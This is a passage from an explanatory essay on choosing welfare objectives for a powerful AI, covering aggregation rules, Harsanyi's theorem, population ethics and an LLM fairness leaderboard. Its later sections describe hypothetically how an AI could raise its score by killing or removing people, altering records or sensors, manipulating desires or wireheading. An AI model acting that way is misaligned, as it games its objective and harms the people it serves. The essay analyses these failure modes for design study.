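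The rule based on the lowest score, known as maximin, implies that no benefit to better-off people can justify making the worst-off person any worse off. Many people associate it with the philosopher John Rawls, though he applied it to social institutions and goods such as income, not to happiness. The rule seems reasonable when it protects Chidi from a fall from 5 to 2, but it would also protect him from a fall from 5 to 4.9, even if that kept a million people at 6 who would otherwise rise to 10.

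The product counts changes in proportion, so doubling one person's score makes up for halving another's. Compared with Plan Y, Plan X raises Ana's and Ben's scores by a third each and cuts Chidi's by 60%. This multiplies the product by 4/3 × 4/3 × 0.4, or about 0.71, so Plan Y wins. The size of a person's unit doesn't affect the ranking. If each of Chidi's points is worth two of the others', both products double and Plan Y still wins. Baccelli uses rules of this kind to show that social choice is possible without assuming comparable units, provided that everyone's scale has a true zero and all scores are positive. The ranking does depend on where zero is. If Chidi feels 5 points better than he says under both plans, the products become 448 for Plan X and 360 for Plan Y, and Plan X wins. If one person's score is 0, the product is 0 however happy everyone else is.

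Adding square roots gives each extra point less weight the higher a person's score already is, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Chidi's rise from 2 to 5 adds 0.82, while Ana's and Ben's rises from 6 to 8 add 0.38 each, or 0.76 together. Unlike maximin, this rule lets a large enough gain to the better-off outweigh a loss to Chidi. But there is no special reason to use the square root. A designer could raise each score to some other power, and Plan Y wins if that power is below about 0.61, where the plans tie, while Plan X wins if it is higher. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call the whole family generalized utilitarianism. Like the plain sum, all these rules have the advantage that the scores of people unaffected by a choice never influence it.

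### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The strongest argument for adding up people's happiness goes back to Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns gambles (any actions with uncertain results) and assumes a fixed population. Greaves states the assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* as follows:

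1. The ranking of gambles from best to worst overall meets the conditions of expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out for one person's preferences.
2. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person also meets those conditions.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

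From the first two assumptions, there is a scale V for overall value and a scale u for each person, and a gamble's place on any of these scales is its expected value. The third implies that if two gambles give everyone the same expected u, they have the same V. So V depends only on the list of people's u values. Now consider a coin flip between two outcomes. On each person's scale it lies exactly halfway between them, and it lies halfway between them on V too. The same holds for any other probabilities. So V can't curve as people's values rise and fall, and the only functions without curves have the form

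V = a1u1 + a2u2 + ... + anun

plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. Each weight a is positive, because making one person better off and nobody worse off must raise V.

A curved rule can make an AI act against one person's interests even when nobody else is affected. Suppose an AI maximizes the expected sum of the square roots of these utilities. It can give Ana 4 for certain or flip a coin to give her 0 or 9. The flip is better for her because its expected utility is 4.5. But its expected square root is only 1.5, compared with 2 for the certain option, so the AI refuses the flip.

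Maximin has a similar problem. Suppose a coin flip decides which of Ana and Ben gets 9 and which gets 0, and Chidi is at 9 either way. Ana and Ben each expect 4.5, but an AI using maximin would choose to give them 4 each, because the coin flip always leaves one of them at 0.

AI designers have reason to take this argument seriously because it doesn't require them to favor utilitarianism, only to choose consistently under risk and respect unanimous interests. An online post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies it to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to have an AI pursue what people would want if they knew more.

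The theorem does not show that the weights are equal. Since the unit of each person's u is arbitrary, doubling Chidi's numbers and halving his weight leaves V unchanged. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. To get from a weighted sum to the average, a designer must still put everyone's utilities on a common scale and require anonymity.

Harsanyi also reached the average more directly, through the observer who imagines living other people's lives. If she has an equal chance of being each person, her expected score is the average, so she chooses Plan X. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own place in it would instead guard against ending up in the worst position. An observer who followed that rule in every gamble would be extremely cautious. She would take a guaranteed 5 over a gamble that gives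 her 10 except for a one-in-a-million chance of 4.9.

### Do Harsanyi's numbers measure welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem come from rankings of gambles and need not measure welfare. Suppose that for Chidi, a certain happiness score of 2.5 is exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 10. Then 2.5 is halfway between 0 and 10 on his utility scale, though only a quarter of the way in happiness. His utility behaves like the square root of his happiness. If the same is true of Ana and Ben, and all three have equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is the sum of the square roots of their happiness scores, which is higher under Plan Y. The theorem is therefore compatible with giving priority to less happy people.

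When Sen pressed this point, Harsanyi replied that refusing to call these utilities "welfare" would only disguise that one was a utilitarian. Greaves thinks he was essentially right. Before decision theory, people could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but words like "welfare" may not have had a precise enough meaning to determine how much better. If so, it is legitimate to use gambles to make the idea precise, and Sen and Weymark's objection is only about how to use the word "welfare".

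This is a good defence of Harsanyi but not of W. A designer who takes happiness scores from a questionnaire or a measure of pleasure has numbers that don't come from gambles. Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to add those numbers unless they happen to match the utilities that come from gambles.

### Fair lotteries

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the assumption that society should rank gambles as a rational individual does. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* illustrates the objection with one kidney and two patients, here called Ana and Ben. Each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. The total is 1 whoever gets the kidney, so a coin flip also has an expected total of 1, and an AI that maximizes the sum has no reason to prefer the flip. Many people think the flip is better because it gives both patients a chance. But under expected utility theory, a gamble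 between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either one.

A defender of the sum can reply that the outcomes are incompletely described, because losing a fair coin flip differs from being passed over without a chance. If being passed over lowers Ben's score by an extra 0.1, giving Ana the kidney totals 0.9, while the coin flip still totals 1. But this reply fails if unfairness doesn't affect a person's score, as when h measures pleasure and Ben never learns how the AI decided. It also risks explaining away every counterexample, since a defender could add a new harm whenever the sum gives an unwelcome answer.

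Another reply is that if flipping a coin is better than simply giving Ana the kidney, the AI seems to have a reason to keep flipping even after she wins. To stop, it must consider that Ben has already had his chance. Considering this is sensible, but Ben's chance is a fact about the past, not about how happy anyone will be.

A designer could have the AI flip a coin whenever the totals are equal, which wouldn't reduce total happiness. The disagreement matters more when the totals differ slightly. If Ana would gain 1.01 from the kidney and Ben would gain 1, an AI that maximizes the sum always gives it to Ana, while someone who agrees with Diamond would probably still flip the coin.

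### Utility monsters

Robert Nozick described a utility monster, a being that gains far more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Suppose each apple gives Ben 1 point of happiness and the monster 100, and both score 0 without apples. An AI would divide 100 apples between them as follows.

| Rule | Apples for Ben | Apples for the monster |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 100 |
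| Sum of square roots | About 1 | About 99 |
| Product | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest score | About 99 | About 1 |

Prioritarianism hardly helps Ben, because taking the square root doesn't offset the monster's hundredfold advantage. Maximizing the product splits the apples evenly, however efficient the monster is. Maximin deals with this monster but is vulnerable to a different one, a miserable being whose score barely rises however much the AI gives it. As long as that being remains the worst-off, the AI gives it everything.

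Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life. If he is right, people's horror at the example is weak evidence against utilitarianism. A utilitarian can also argue that ordinary people benefit less from each extra apple, so maximizing the sum of human happiness rarely means giving everything to one person. Both points are reasonable as long as the recipients are human.

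In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that future digital minds might have a much greater capacity for welfare than humans. They might need fewer resources than a human body does, enjoy longer or more intense pleasures, and run faster. If a mind has a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, a hedonist who adds up moments has to count all of it. Shulman and Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries". If they are included in the average, an AI maximizing the combined score W has a reason to give them nearly all resources.

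Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. If digital minds made the world rich enough, humans could live very well on their 0.01%, and a utilitarian would lose almost nothing. But a strict maximizer would reject the compromise, since giving digital minds the last 0.01% too would produce slightly more happiness. Hibbard's limits of 0 and 1 would stop any one mind from dominating, but only by ignoring any real difference in capacity for happiness.

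### Language models as allocators

When a language model decides who gets work or treatment, its choices favour some ways of trading one person's benefit against another's, even if nobody has given it a rule. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models by having each one hand out tasks to 12 smaller language models under anonymous labels. The tasks were mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts, arranged in 63 sequences of 50. The researchers grouped them so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout a sequence. An allocator could therefore get better results by relying on a few strong recipients, or accept worse results to spread the work more evenly.

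Tasks stand for job opportunities, so a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it receives. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one recipient has everything. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on their length. The final score is fairness multiplied by efficiency. After each round, the allocator saw the fairness and efficiency measures. Shi and colleagues also ran simple rules for comparison.

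| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the top model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High, the bottom model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Choose among the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Random choice was fairer than all 20 models and outscored 15 of them. Two of the simple rules outscored all 20. Conversational skill predicted the results poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for first on a public chat leaderboard, came 19th.

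Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly utilitarian, but this label doesn't fit the design well. A utilitarian maximizes total welfare, measured here as the number of tasks received. Apart from repeat attempts at failed tasks, that total is the same however an allocator divides the work, so a utilitarian would have no reason to concentrate it. The models seem to have favoured output instead, but even the best of them reached an efficiency of only 69.46, compared with 122.19 for the simple rule. One reason for the gap is that the allocators started with a public rating of each recipient, and some of the weaker allocators kept relying on those ratings over the results they saw.

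The models' choices also changed easily with their instructions. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. In a test of ten models, prompts that threatened penalties for inequality or promised rewards for equality raised fairness by an average of 0.08 and lowered efficiency by about 6 or 7 points. So the results describe a model's behavior under particular instructions more than a settled view of fairness.

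The experiment is also only distantly related to human welfare. There is no evidence that a small language model is better off for receiving another mathematics problem, and a person with plenty of work may not want more. The order of the leaderboard also depends on how Shi and colleagues combined fairness and efficiency. DeepSeek-V3-0324 ranks first when they multiply the two, but Kimi-K2 would rank first on fairness alone and Hunyuan-TurboS on efficiency alone.

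## Who is included in the average

So far the same three people have existed whatever the AI chose. An AI that can affect who lives and who is born can also raise W by changing the number of people. Under Plan X, Ana and Ben are at 8 and Chidi is at 2, so the average is 6. If Chidi disappears and the other two stay at 8, the average rises to 8 but the total falls from 18 to 16. The change is therefore an improvement under the average objective but not under the total objective.

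If the designer counts only one country's residents, the AI can also raise the average without killing anyone, by moving Chidi abroad. If everyone in the other country is at 1, his arrival raises the average there too, although nobody is happier. The designer also has to say what W is when nobody is left, because zero divided by zero is undefined.

### Averages at a moment and over a lifetime

A momentary average covers the people alive at a given time. A lifetime average adds up the happiness in each person's whole life and divides by the number of people who ever live.

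Suppose Ana and Chidi are the only two people, and each would live for 80 years, Ana with a happiness score of 8 and Chidi with a score of 2. Multiplying score by years gives Ana a lifetime total of 640 and Chidi 160, so the lifetime average is 400. If the AI kills Chidi at 40, his total falls to 80 and the lifetime average falls to 360, but the momentary average rises from 5 to 8 for the next 40 years. Ana may grieve, but her score would have to drop by 3 points for all of those years to cancel the gain.

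Hibbard's rule of treating the dead as maximally unhappy protects Chidi much as the lifetime average does. Neither protects people who have not been born. If the AI prevents Chidi's birth, the momentary average is 8 throughout and the lifetime average is 640, both higher than if he had lived. Anyone whose life would contain less happiness than the average lowers it by being born, however much they would have enjoyed being alive.

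Small changes in the definition of the average can again give the AI a reason to kill. If the designer averages over all the years that anyone lives, the average is 800 / 160 = 5 when Chidi reaches 80 and 720 / 120 = 6 when he dies at 40. According to Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), the philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguished at least twelve versions of the average view in 1982.

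### The Sadistic Conclusion

In the next examples, 0 is neutral and negative scores represent lives that are bad for the people living them. Suppose 100 people are at 9, and an AI that maximizes the average must add one of two groups without affecting anyone already there. Adding 100 people at 5 lowers the average to 7, while adding 10 people at −5 lowers it only to 7.73. The AI therefore creates ten people who would be better off never having lived rather than a hundred who would be glad to be alive.

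*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) uses the name "Sadistic Conclusion" for the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. It also recalls a case that Derek Parfit called Hell Three, in which most people have terrible lives and the tyrants who torment them truthfully promise that any children their victims have will suffer slightly less. If 100 people have a welfare of −9, adding 100 more at −8 raises the average to −8.5, so an AI maximizing the average would favor those births.

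A defender can say that the name is unfair. In the example with 100 people at 9, the average objective doesn't favor misery, since it ranks adding nobody above adding either group. Anyone who thinks that adding moderately happy people can make things worse is also close to accepting the conclusion. If adding each such person makes things a little worse, adding enough of them will be worse than adding one slightly miserable person. A blog post, *Embracing the “sadistic” conclusion*, calls accepting it trivial, for different reasons. But this defense assumes that adding people at 5 makes things worse, even though they harm nobody and like their lives. It also fails in Hell Three, where the average objective ranks adding miserable people above adding nobody.

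### Past and distant lives

Whether a new life raises the average lifetime happiness depends on how happy everyone else's life has been, including people who died long ago. A child whose lifetime happiness would be 6 raises the average if everyone else who ever lived averaged 5, and lowers it if they averaged 7. Parfit objected that research into how happy the ancient Egyptians were cannot be relevant to whether a couple should have children. The same objection applies to counting people on distant planets.

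This dependence has a surprising consequence. Suppose N people exist whatever the AI does, with an average of c, and the AI adds n people with an average of x. The overall average changes by

n(x − c) / (N + n)

If N is far larger than any group the AI might add, the denominator is nearly the same for every option. The AI then ranks its options by n(x − c), the total amount by which the added people's scores exceed c, so the more people it adds with scores above c, the better. Tarsney and Thomas prove this as a general theorem, and in the version published in 2024 they extend it from the order of the options to how much better one is than another.

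Even a modest number of unaffected people can change which option an average objective favors. Suppose the AI can add either 10 people at happiness level 9 or 100 people at level 3, and everyone else is at level 1. If nobody else exists, the average is higher with the 10 people. But their happiness above level 1 totals 80, while the larger group's totals 200. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, the average favors adding the larger group once there are more than 50 other people.

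The others actually number far more than that. About 100 billion humans have ever lived. If other mammals count too, the total is about 6.6 × 10^17, assuming that 100 billion of them have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out and that a tenth are replaced each year. A designer might count an animal for less than a person. A mouse has about 1/2,875 as many neurons in its cortex as a human, but even if every mammal counted for only that fraction, together they would count as much as about 2.3 × 10^14 people, nearly 30,000 times the number now alive. Tarsney and Thomas suggest, while stressing how speculative this is, that the average welfare of short-lived wild animals is close to zero and probably slightly negative. In that case c is about 0, and an AI maximizing the average over all these lives would behave almost like one maximizing the total.

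The designer could tell the AI to ignore the past and average only over people it can still affect. The AI may then work against its own later choices, as in this example adapted from Tarsney and Thomas. This century, the AI must create either one person with a happiness level of 0, who lives only this century, or one person at −1, who lives only in the next. Next century, it must create either three people at 5 or one at 6.

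Suppose an AI maximizes average happiness but leaves out people whose lives are over. This century it can create one person at happiness 0, who will be dead by next century, or one at −1, who will still be alive. Next century it can create one person at 6 or three at 5. If it creates the person at 0, it will ignore that life next century and create the one person at 6, so the average over both centuries will be 3. If it creates the person at −1, that person will still count next century. Adding three people at 5 will then bring the average to 3.5, while adding one at 6 would bring it to only 2.5, so the AI will create the three. Since 3.5 is better than 3, the AI creates someone with a bad life this century in order to influence its own later choice. Creating the person at 0 and then the three at 5 would have given an average of 3.75. An AI that could commit to a plan might avoid this worse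 outcome, but it would have to keep to the plan even when its own objective favored something else.

### The total objective and the Repugnant Conclusion

The total objective avoids these problems. Past lives add the same amount to every option, so they cannot affect the choice. If Chidi's life is good for him, killing him or preventing his birth lowers the total. Adding a life with negative welfare always lowers the total and adding one with positive welfare always raises it, which rules out the Sadistic Conclusion.

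But the total can also go up because there are more people, even if each of them is much worse off. Compare two populations.

| | People | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 9 | 90 billion |
| Z | 1 trillion | 0.1 | 100 billion |

If a higher total of happiness makes a population better, then for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Arrhenius, paraphrasing Parfit, describes two ways a life might be barely worth living. It might contain just enough ecstasy to outweigh its agony, or it might contain nothing better than potatoes and piped background music.

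Maximizing total happiness can also favor creating new people over helping existing ones. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people, each with a happiness level of 1. An AI can either raise them all to 2 or leave them as they are and create new people at 1.5. If it maximizes the average, it helps the existing people, no matter how many new people it could create. If it maximizes the total, it creates new people whenever it can create more than about 6.7 billion.

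How far an AI would reduce each person's happiness to support more people depends on the resources needed to make people happy. Suppose each person's score is the natural logarithm of their consumption, so a consumption of 1 gives a neutral life, and the AI has 500 billion units to share out. Ten billion people would get 50 units each and score 3.9, for a total of 39 billion. The total is highest with about 184 billion people, who get 2.7 units each and score 1. Beyond that, adding people lowers everyone else's combined score by more than the newcomers add. Under these assumptions, the AI stops well short of lives barely worth living, but it still gives up about three quarters of each person's happiness to have 18 times as many people.

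### Finding the neutral level

To use the total objective, a designer has to know the level of happiness above which a life is worth living. This neutral level may not be 0 on a survey scale. If it is v, a person with happiness h adds h − v to the total. Chidi, whose happiness is 2 under Plan X, adds 1 if v is 1 and subtracts 1 if v is 3. If v is 3, an AI maximizing the total would score Plan X higher if he did not exist.

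A lifetime average needs a neutral level, unlike a momentary average, because subtracting the same amount from every score lowers every momentary average equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. When a year at 0 was neutral, killing Chidi at 40 lowered the lifetime average. If 3 is neutral, Ana's life is worth 400 units and Chidi's −80, so the lifetime average is 160. Killing him at 40 leaves his life at −40 and raises the average to 180.

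The choice of neutral level also affects ordinary spending decisions. Samuelsson and colleagues compare two programmes for 100 people whose life satisfaction is 6. One raises them to 8 for a year, a gain of 200 points. The other lets each of them live a year longer at 6, which is worth 600 points if the neutral level is 0, but only 100 if it is 5. The two programmes are worth the same if the neutral level is 4.

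Researchers have sometimes simply picked a neutral level, the level of life satisfaction below which a life is bad for the person living it. If that level is 0, nobody on the scale can have a life that is bad for them. If it is 5, a large share of the world's population does. In a British pilot survey, Samuelsson and colleagues asked 79 participants at what level of satisfaction their own life would stop being worth living, ignoring its effects on others. The average answer was 1.26. Samuelsson and colleagues also cite three other small surveys: an unpublished British one by Peasgood and colleagues, one by the research organisation IDinsight, and pilot work by the think tank Rethink Priorities.

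| Survey | Participants | Average neutral level, out of 10 | What Chidi's 2 would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDinsight | 70 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | 79 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Peasgood and colleagues | 75 | About 2 | About 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | 35 | 2.49 | −0.49 |

These figures are close enough for most purposes, but whether Chidi's life counts as worth living depends on which one is used. The surveys also measured slightly different things. Rethink Priorities used a scale from 0 (the worst suffering) to 100 (the greatest happiness), which is divided by ten here.

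The pilot also asked people where they would put themselves if they were exactly as satisfied as dissatisfied. The average was 5.30, and 69.5% answered 5. If welfare is simply life satisfaction, the answers to the two questions should match, because a person who is more dissatisfied than satisfied would have negative welfare. Participants may have thought that something besides satisfaction makes life worth living, such as feeling happy from day to day.

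There are other reasons to be careful with the 1.26. Nearly half the participants answered 0, the lowest number available, and some might have gone lower. Participants were also judging when their own lives would stop being worth living, but an AI deciding on births needs to know when a new life is worth creating. Someone with friends and unfinished plans may want to go on living at a level too low to be a good reason to create a new person.

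### Raising the bar for new lives

A designer might accept that lives just above neutral are good for the people living them, but deny that adding such lives makes the world better. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed critical-level views, on which each person contributes their score minus a critical level k, set above neutral. With k at 2, population A is worth 70 billion and Z is worth −1.9 trillion, so the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows.

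The Sadistic Conclusion comes back, though, because adding 100 people at 1 now lowers the total by 100 points, while adding 10 people at −5 lowers it by only 70. Arrhenius points out a stranger result: a group can rank lower than another even though it is larger and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other. For example, 300 people at 1.5 are worth −150, while 100 people at 1 are worth −100. If humanity were below the critical level, an AI using this rule could turn down a change that made everyone happier because it also led to more births.

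The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried a compromise in which each additional person counts for less as the population grows. He multiplied average happiness by the sum 1 + k + k² and so on, with one term for each person and k between 0 and 1. (This k is not the critical level.) The rule behaves like the total for small populations and like the average for large ones. Arrhenius tests it with k set to 0.9 and a starting population of one person with a happiness of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so this rule too can favor adding an unhappy person over adding happy ones.

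Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If Chidi never exists, his absence harms nobody, so an AI need not create him, and it has no reason to fill the world with people at 0.1. This matches how many people think about having children, since few believe that a couple who decide against having a happy child have wronged that child.

But many choices affect who will be born, because they change when people meet and have children. Suppose an AI can run the economy in one of two ways. The next century's people would have a happiness level of 9 under the first, and an entirely different set of people would have a level of 3 under the second. If the AI chooses the second, none of those people can complain, since they would not otherwise have existed. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer the first.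 It also gives the AI no reason to avoid creating a child who would live in agony, unless the designer adds a special rule for bad lives.

Treating new lives as neutral also leads to inconsistency, as John Broome has argued. If creating a child at a wellbeing level of 5 and creating the same child at 8 are each exactly as good as creating nobody, then 5 must be as good as 8. But 8 is plainly better for the child. Some person-affecting views also fail to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Near the end of his life, Parfit proposed a more elaborate view that he thought avoided it, but Masny (2020), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, argues that even the best version does not.

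### An impossibility proof

These failures have a common cause. The next argument, related to Parfit's mere addition paradox, starts from two principles that most people find reasonable.

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse.
2. If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and has higher average welfare, it is better than the other.

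A is the 10 billion people at 9. A+ is A plus 990 billion people at 0.01, whose lives are just worth living. Nobody in A is affected by the addition, so by principle 1, A+ is not worse than A.

A+ has the same number of people as Z, the trillion people at 0.1. The total in A+ is 90 billion plus 9.9 billion, or 99.9 billion, so its average is just under 0.1. Z has a slightly higher average and everyone in it is equally well off, so Z is better than A+ by principle 2.

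If Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then Z is better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Similar numbers would work for any starting population, however happy its members. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must give up one of the two principles or something in the logic that connects them.

The average objective and critical-level views give up principle 1, which Parfit himself came to doubt for cases like A+, where the added people are far worse off than everyone else. Arrhenius therefore proved a stronger theorem without it. He requires three further conditions. First, a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other. Second, if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still. Third, for some number n, adding n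 people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.

No complete ranking of populations based only on welfare can satisfy these three conditions and also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and a preference for an unequal population over an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare. The rules philosophers have proposed violate different requirements from this list.

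| Rule | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Total | Repugnant Conclusion |
| Average | Sadistic Conclusion |
| Critical level | Sadistic Conclusion |
| Sider's rule, which gives the happiest people most weight | Can prefer inequality with a lower average |
| Lowest score | One slightly bad life outweighs any number of excellent ones |

Theodore Sider devised the fourth rule but did not endorse it, because of how it treats inequality. If the happier of two people is given a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.9, the rule ranks scores of 7 and 2.9 (worth 9.61) above scores of 5 and 5 (worth 9.5), even though the equal scores have a higher unweighted total.

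The proof assumes that any two populations can be ranked. Some philosophers reject this, and others, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny that if one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. Arrhenius doubts that incomparability helps if welfare is all that matters and we can compare different people's welfare, because it is then unclear why excellent lives and barely good ones should be incomparable. An AI that cannot rank two futures needs some other way to choose between them, and an AI whose rankings are circular can move from A to A+ to Z and back to A, ranking each no lower than the one before. Peter Eckersley, an AI researcher, took theorems like these as a reason to give AI systems uncertain objectives.

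### Whether the Repugnant Conclusion must be avoided

One response is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They did not say that the conclusion is true, and they disagreed about why a theory need not avoid it.

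Some philosophers distrust the intuition that a small, happy population is better than Z, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. People cannot picture a trillion lives, and they are bad at seeing how many small amounts add up. They may imagine themselves among the population, which favors the smaller and happier one. They may also mistake a life barely worth living for a bad life, which is easy to do because the neutral level, above which a life is worth living, is so uncertain. If it is near 1.3 on a life-satisfaction scale, a person barely above it sounds miserable, but if it is near 5, many people alive today have lives like those in Z.

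The average objective also does not fully avoid the conclusion. Suppose 8.9 trillion people already exist at 0, and an AI can add either A or Z. Either addition raises the average to about 0.0101. If any more people exist at 0, adding Z gives the higher average. The number of mammals that have ever lived is tens of thousands of times larger than 8.9 trillion, so if the average includes them, an AI given this objective to keep it from choosing Z may choose Z anyway.

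Zuber and colleagues also suggest that populations as large as Z may never be possible, so theories that disagree about Z might still give the same advice in practice. This is reassuring for a government deciding on child benefits, but less so for a designer choosing what a very powerful AI should maximize. Such an AI would look for ways to make large populations possible, and digital minds might each need few resources.

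Agreement among 29 experts is also not an argument in itself, and Baker (2024) notes that many people still think a theory must avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and its negative counterpart. The negative version says that for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse. A total objective implies this too. A billion people at −0.1 add up to −100 million, while a million people at −10 add up to −10 million, so an AI maximizing the total would choose the second outcome.

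Giving up the demand to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would not solve the problem. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) replaces that demand with a weaker, more intuitive condition, and the conditions still conflict. Better measurement is unlikely to help either, since another of Arrhenius's theorems assumes much less about how precisely we can measure welfare.

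### Three objectives for a powerful AI

Economists usually take population growth as given when they model social welfare. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what different objectives would mean for an AI powerful enough to control the population and redistribute consumption. In their basic formula, the value of each moment t is

e^(−ρt) × u(C) × M

where u(C) is the utility people get from consumption C, M is the probability that humanity has survived until then, and ρ is the rate at which the AI discounts the future. The AI adds up these values over all future time.

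This basic version is their average objective. It ignores the number of people, so it resembles the momentary average rather than the lifetime one. The total objective multiplies each moment's value by the population. If the population grows at rate n, the discount factor becomes e^((n−ρ)t), up to a constant. With 1% population growth and a 2% discount rate, an AI maximizing the total would weigh the future as heavily as one maximizing the average with a 1% discount rate. The third objective replaces C with the consumption of whoever has least.

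Growiec and Prettner conclude that a powerful AI maximizing total happiness would create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. One maximizing average happiness would keep the population small, by means that might range from birth control to killing. One maximizing the happiness of only the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount.

They reach these outcomes by informal argument, not from the equations, in which the AI chooses only consumption. The logarithmic example above shows that maximizing the total need not push people all the way down to neutral. They also say an AI maximizing the average would not care how consumption is distributed, but this is because they apply u to everyone's combined consumption. If the AI averaged each person's own utility, and an extra unit of consumption helped people less the more they already had,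 it would redistribute too. The objective based on the worst-off covers only people who exist at the time, so an AI could also raise it by removing the worst-off. Removing Chidi, for example, raises the lowest score under Plan X from 2 to 8.

Their more general formula includes a parameter ν, between 0 and 1, for how much population size matters. Applied to average welfare, it ranks populations by

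N^ν × average

where N is the number of people. Setting ν to 1 gives the total and setting it to 0 gives the average. A designer might hope that a value in between would avoid both extremes, and for A and Z it does, since A ranks higher whenever ν is below about 0.98. But at ν = 0.5, a population at 0.1 overtakes A once it exceeds 81 trillion people. For any ν above 0, some number of barely good lives is enough.

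The danger of the extremes is clearest when an AI can choose a population of any size. Suppose one person living alone, with everything the AI could provide, would have a happiness level of 10.

| Population | Total | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 billion people at 9 | 90 billion | 9 | 9 |
| 1 trillion people at 0.1 | 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 |

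An AI maximizing the total would choose the trillion people, and one maximizing either the average or the lowest score would choose the single person. None of the three would choose the ten billion people at 9.

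## What a powerful AI would do to raise the score

Removing people is only one way to raise W. If the population stays fixed at Ana, Ben and Chidi, an AI could still raise their scores by improving their lives, as the designer intends, or by methods that do them no good. The methods that would work depend on what h is and how the designer measures it.

### Routes to a higher score

| What the AI does | Where this raises the score |
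|---|---|
| Improves people's lives | Any definition, if the measure registers the improvement |
| Gets people to give higher answers for the same feelings | Questionnaires, and models that predict people's answers |
| Lowers people's expectations | Life satisfaction, and fulfilled desires if people give up the unfulfilled ones |
| Gives people desires that are easy to satisfy | Fulfilled desires |
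| Stimulates pleasure directly | Pleasure minus pain |
| Alters the records, sensors or model that produce the scores | Any definition |
| Changes who is counted | Any average, even of perfectly measured happiness |

Coaching people's answers and altering the records both leave h unchanged, so a better measure would remove the gain. But if h is defined as fulfilled desires, an AI can raise h itself by changing what people want. Suppose it persuades Ana, who wants to be a surgeon, that she would rather collect stamps. Once she has the stamps, she is better off by the designer's own definition, and a better measure would not reveal a mistake. Counting only fully informed desires would block persuasion that relies on lies, but not a drug that changes what she would want if she knew all the facts.

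An objective list of goods gives the AI fewer ways to game the score, since stamps don't supply friendship or knowledge. But the designer still has to choose how to measure those goods. If the AI measures friendship by the number of messages people exchange, it can raise the score by getting them to send more messages.

### Wireheading

Wireheading means producing pleasure without its normal causes, for instance by stimulating the brain directly. Suppose an implant takes an AI 30 units of effort and keeps a person's pleasure at 10 out of 10. The three people under Plan X score 8, 8 and 2, so giving each of them an implant would take 90 units and raise the total from 18 to 30. If h is pleasure minus pain, this measurement is correct. A consistent hedonist has to say that all three people would then be as well off as the scale allows, provided they stay alive and the implants keep working.

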